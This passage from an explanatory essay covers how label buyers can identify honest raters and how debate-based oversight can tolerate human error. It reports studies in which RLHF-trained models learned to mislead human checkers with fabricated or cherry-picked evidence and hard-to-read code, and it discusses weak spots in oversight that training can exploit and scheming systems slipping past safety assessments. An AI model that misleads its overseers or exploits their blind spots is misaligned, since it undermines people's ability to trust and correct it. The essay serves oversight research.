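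For example, on the panel with two honest raters and three who reverse their own judgements, an agreement model is right only 5.8% of the time, but the pattern of agreement still divides the raters into two groups. The buyer only has to find out which group to believe. If the buyer correctly answers ten of the questions and compares one rater from each group, the honest rater will match more of the buyer's answers 99.7% of the time. The buyer can then rely on the two honest raters, who are right 80% of the time if the buyer settles their disagreements by tossing a coin.

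In general, honest raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form a group containing a share α of all raters. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large. If 20% of raters are honest, there can be at most five. The buyer tests each large group against the trusted ratings and keeps the best one.

In a large project, two raters may have no items in common, so the buyer can't group raters by comparing them in pairs. Steinhardt and colleagues instead imagine a complete table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Honest raters' rows would be nearly identical, so the table should contain few distinct patterns. Their algorithm looks for a simple table that fits the available ratings, then averages the rows that best match the buyer's own. It also limits how many items each row can mark as good. Without that limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items could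 outweigh honest raters who praised only a tenth.

Let β be the share of items the buyer wants to keep, and let t be the acceptable shortfall in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constant factors, the method succeeds at least 99% of the time if there are equal numbers of raters and items and

ratings from each rater ≥ 1 / (β × α³ × t⁴)

ratings from the buyer ≥ ln(1 / (α × β × t)) / (β × t²)

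Neither number grows with the size of the project, so a buyer with a million items doesn't need to rate more of them than a buyer with a hundred thousand.

The required numbers of ratings are still large. If 40% of raters are honest and the buyer wants the best fifth of items with a shortfall of at most 0.1, the formulas give about 2,400 ratings for the buyer and 780,000 for each rater. The buyer's share would cost about $6,000 at $2.50 per rating. The raters' share is impractical, since NVIDIA's dataset kept an average of about 19 labels per rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think each rater's share could probably be much smaller. The improved formula they hope for would give about 460, which is still more than most short projects could collect. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that an honest minority can be enough than as a practical method for using one.

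### Why the buyer's own ratings are indispensable

If fewer than half of the raters are honest, an attacker can build a second camp that behaves exactly like the honest one but with the items shuffled. For example, if honest raters praise item 12 and criticise item 40, the fake camp might do the reverse, with the same consistency and the same rate of small mistakes. The two camps are then statistically identical, so no analysis of their ratings can reveal which is honest without a judgement from outside.

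*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a method that uses only the raters' answers and can, in principle, tolerate a dishonest majority. For yes/no questions, it needs just five honest raters with different patterns of error. This is compatible with the previous result because the method assumes that the honest raters fit the Dawid-Skene model and the adversaries do not. A group of adversaries that imitated honest raters would break this assumption by fitting the model equally well.

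The buyer's ratings also have to be independent of the attacker. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the buyer rates randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished, so the dishonest raters can't know which items the buyer will rate.

### Chatbots, users and preferences

The theorem requires honest raters to make their mistakes independently. Raters who copy from a chatbot break this condition, but the buyer can count them among the unreliable raters. If enough people still work independently, their combined ratings can be more accurate than the chatbot's. Suppose the chatbot is right on 80% of the buyer's test items and the combined ratings of a large honest group are right on 95%. With enough test items, the buyer will see the difference and choose the honest group.

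This reasoning fails if too few people work independently. Each time the honest share halves, the formula requires eight times as many ratings from each rater. The reasoning also fails if the chatbot is more accurate than the honest raters, since the buyer will then choose the copiers, and perhaps should on a purely factual question. People who use a chatbot only for difficult items don't fit the model of either an honest rater or an imposter, because they look honest on the easy items but share errors on the hard ones.

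The theorem applies less well to votes from a chatbot's users, because its proof requires the buyer to assign items to raters at random, and users vote on answers to their own prompts. An attacker can therefore choose a subject on which hardly anyone else votes, where the buyer may find no group of honest raters. A developer could get closer to the theorem's conditions by showing users randomly chosen answers to other people's prompts, if privacy rules allowed it.

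For preference labels, the main difficulty is defining a "reliable" rater. Steinhardt and colleagues count raters as reliable only if they broadly share the label buyer's ranking. Some may be harsher than others, but they should tend to agree with the buyer when the buyer thinks one item is much better than another. This definition is reasonable when raters check responses for factual errors or apply the developer's own judgement to more cases.

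It is not reasonable when raters are supposed to represent the public. If 60% of people prefer formal answers and 40% prefer friendly ones, honest raters will split into two groups. A buyer who likes friendly answers will choose the smaller group, and the method will treat the majority as imposters. A small sample of the public, with verified identities, could provide the trusted ratings instead of the buyer. But its members would also disagree, and the method would still return a single ranking when the developer needed to know how opinion was divided.

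## How much error oversight of stronger AI can absorb

In the cases covered so far, bad labels make up a fixed share of a dataset. That share can grow when people judge the answers of a system more capable than they are, because training rewards the system for answers that people approve, including those they approve by mistake. In this section, ε is the share of questions that people answer wrongly, for whatever reason.

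### When training seeks out mistakes

Suppose five raters check whether a system's claims are true. On ordinary questions, which make up 99% of the total, each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. On the remaining 1%, all five approve false claims, perhaps because a certain kind of invalid statistical argument looks sound to anyone without specialist training. The majority is right on 94.2% of ordinary questions and 93.3% of all questions, so the shared errors lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

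At first, 1% of the system's claims fall in the weak spot, where false claims always win approval. Suppose each round of training therefore doubles the odds that the system makes a claim there. After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, so 91% of its claims fall in the weak spot and the majority is right only 8.3% of the time. The raters have not become worse, and on a test of ordinary questions their majority would still be right 93.3% of the time. Extra raters with the same training would make the same mistake.

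Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed a similar effect in real training, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to check each answer or ten to check each program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, although it was barely more correct. In one question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. The time limits probably made people easier to mislead.

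A grader's mistakes can spread more easily when they concern one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a grader approved wrong answers in no particular pattern, the models learned which ones it rewarded during training, but did no better than chance at getting wrong answers approved on new questions. Mistakes about one kind of question did spread. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. In one test, changing the grader's verdict on only those twelve from "right" to "wrong" raised the share of other such capitals that the model knew but refused to give from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five AI judges didn't prevent this, because the judges doubted the same answers. The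 experiment used AI and artificial graders, so it doesn't show how far a bias shared by human raters would spread.

### Debate with an allowance for human error

Debate is a method for helping people judge claims they could not check alone. One AI system defends a claim and another challenges it. The defender splits the claim into simpler ones, the challenger disputes one of them, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. If a claim is true whenever all its parts are, a false claim must have a false part, and a good challenger can lead the judge to it.

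The outcome then depends on the judge's answer to one small question. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats debate as a shortcut through a long computation that consults people at many points. If human mistakes would make the full computation give an unsafe answer, the shortcut doesn't help. Irving, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. The debate gets an extra rule:

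1. After seeing the claim, the challenger commits to a way of selecting questions whose answers it may overwrite.
2. The developer draws sample questions to check that the challenger selects no more than a share ε of them.
3. The debate proceeds as usual, except that the challenger decides the answer to any question it has selected.

If both systems have unlimited ability, the defender can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. If people are wrong on no more than that share, the challenger can correct exactly those mistakes, so a false claim cannot win by exploiting them. A true claim also loses if no argument for it survives such errors, so a defeat doesn't show that the claim is false.

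The challenger could not list every question it might want to overwrite, so Irving suggests saving a copy of it before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up, resetting it to its saved state each time. This keeps the selection consistent, but the copy may have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving is also unsure how the guarantee changes when the debaters have limited ability, as real ones do.

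### Which questions count

Error rates depend on which questions people are asked, so a low rate on natural questions doesn't make the debate safe. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach people once the debaters have learned to win. In the five-rater example, the majority is wrong on 6.7% of ordinary questions but on 91.7% of those that training favours. A developer who measured the 6.7% rate and let the challenger overwrite 7% of the answers in the debate would leave most of the mistakes in place.

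The developer could instead use natural questions both to measure errors and to limit overwriting. This restores the guarantee but can make it useless. Suppose there are a million equally likely natural questions and ε is 1%, so the challenger may overwrite 10,000 answers. If only 100 questions are relevant to the claim, the challenger can overwrite the answers to all 100 and defeat the claim even if it is true.

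Using the debate's own questions for both purposes avoids this problem, because the challenger could overwrite only one answer in 100. But the developer would have to believe that people answer 99% of these questions correctly, even though training may have favoured questions that people get wrong. The developer can at least see which questions the trained debaters produce, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. In both cases, the developer is still assuming a limit on human error.

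### Wei Dai's two objections

Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, and can use those answers to estimate ε if they know which distribution to sample from. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this fallback "isn't amazing".

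The first option, like an audit, can reveal mistakes that extra effort corrects, but not those that the larger team shares. The second option shows how much error the developer can allow for, but people may make more than that. Dai's objection therefore seems right for questions on which even the best available experts may be wrong.

Dai also asked what kinds of question have sufficiently robust arguments, and offered an analogy in which the human judge is replaced by an infallible source of answers about whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The debate concerns one program, but the challenger can overwrite a share ε of the answers across all programs. Only a tiny fraction of the answers bear on the program being debated, so the challenger can overwrite all of those. The defender then wins only if it can prove its claim without the source. Dai was unsure how relevant the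 analogy was and asked whether the challenger chooses what to overwrite after seeing the question. Irving's reply didn't address this objection, but in the saved-copy version of the protocol, the challenger does see the question first.

Newer theoretical work avoids the difficulty by counting errors only among the answers that an argument uses. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the answers it uses are wrong. They argue that a result isn't very meaningful if it depends on every human answer being right. They also suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

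*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds robustness into the rules of debate by letting the challenger win if it shows that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the defender lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. Checking one at random then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the defender, and a few checks probably will. If the defender lists only 50 papers, a single wrong entry could make the claim false, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the defender loses because its argument is too fragile.

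Checking a robust argument can also take few human answers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prove that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers that can be wrong without changing the result. In a test with an image classifier in place of people, checking typically took about 76 answers, even for a computation that used 67 million. But the test computations were robust by design, so the test doesn't show how many real questions have robust arguments. AISI, in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, says it knows of no earlier experimental work on how small changes affect oversight methods in practice.

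Asking several people makes an argument more robust only if their mistakes differ, and the five raters in the example would all fail in the weak spot. More checks also give people more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a reviewer who accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. Suppose a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check and a true claim has a 95% chance. After five checks, 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones survive. After ten, 0.1% of false claims and 60% of true ones do. The developer still has to know how often a false claim can pass a check, whatever the AI says to defend it, which is close to the problem that Dai raised.

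### People judging an AI that is usually right

Experiments suggest that human errors are correlated and fairly common when people judge an AI they expect to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

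Participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (it was right on 75% of the questions). Half of the participants also saw research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Everyone revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final verdict.

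The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. When they found no contradictory evidence, many took that as support for the model. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

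Poor suggestions may explain part of the result. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study also used an old model and didn't test a full debate. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better methods.

A preliminary experiment with 192 people gives some reason to show people arguments for both sides. Participants who could talk to a model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

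Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. The team suggests that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

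Debate has produced a more encouraging result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after, but didn't improve when they heard a single expert argue for one answer. An opponent may therefore help people resist a persuasive argument, but these judges were still wrong 42% of the time, a rate far above a small ε.

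The problem may also grow as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate succeeded most often, but all four games became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Correlated errors also matter when people combine many judgements into one conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at AISI consider a plan to have AI systems do the research that establishes whether the next generation is safe. They argue that this could produce overconfident safety assessments even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

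They imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). To see the effect of correlation, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before reading the papers. Suppose also that each paper always gives a favourable result for a system that is not scheming, and does so a quarter of the time for one that is. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to about one in a million (roughly 1/4¹⁰).

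Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, even a scheming system gets ten favourable results. The chance of scheming is then about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure. Each paper may be right about its own uncertainty, so reviewers who check them one at a time could miss the problem.

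Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and systems built from the same model and data tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers may also face far more papers, some with arguments they cannot follow. People might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system, whereas in other fields later experiments often expose it.

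Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate doesn't yet solve this because existing methods assume that the answers to smaller questions are easy to combine. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors may be related in complicated ways. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and they acknowledge that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch. But the same arithmetic applies to human researchers, who would also be overconfident if they shared a mistaken theory.

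### Honest misjudgement and corruption together

A rater who believes a misleading argument gives a label that is wrong but still has integrity. A rater who copies a chatbot or deliberately answers wrongly can give the same label. Honest mistakes should be most common on hard questions, and more time, better explanations or specialist judges may reduce them. Corruption can affect easy questions too, and clearer explanations don't help if the rater doesn't read them.

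Honest mistakes also vary in how dangerous they are. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that some causes of human error produce mostly random mistakes, while others, such as manipulation, can push people in a predictable direction.

Irving's ε has to cover both honest mistakes and corruption. If people honestly misjudge 1% of the questions and corruption makes the answers to another 2% wrong, the challenger must be able to overwrite 3%. A developer who estimated ε from carefully supervised volunteers would probably miss the corruption that occurs in paid work. Spot checks of the paid answers could help, but only where the checker can tell which answers are right. If most raters consulted the system they were judging, they would approve its mistakes even if it had not tried to mislead anyone.

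An individual answer also carries more weight in a debate than in training data. One reversed label among 100,000 comparisons hardly affects a reward model, but the answer to the last question in a debate can decide the outcome. A saboteur who could choose which questions to answer might wait for that one. Assigning questions at random and having several independent people answer each one would make this harder.

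A protocol designed to handle only honest mistakes may steer the debate towards questions simple enough for anyone to answer, but a bribed rater can still answer those questions falsely. Identity checks and process records may catch the bribed rater's accomplices or a rented account, but they would not detect the error if five honest people all fell for the same argument.
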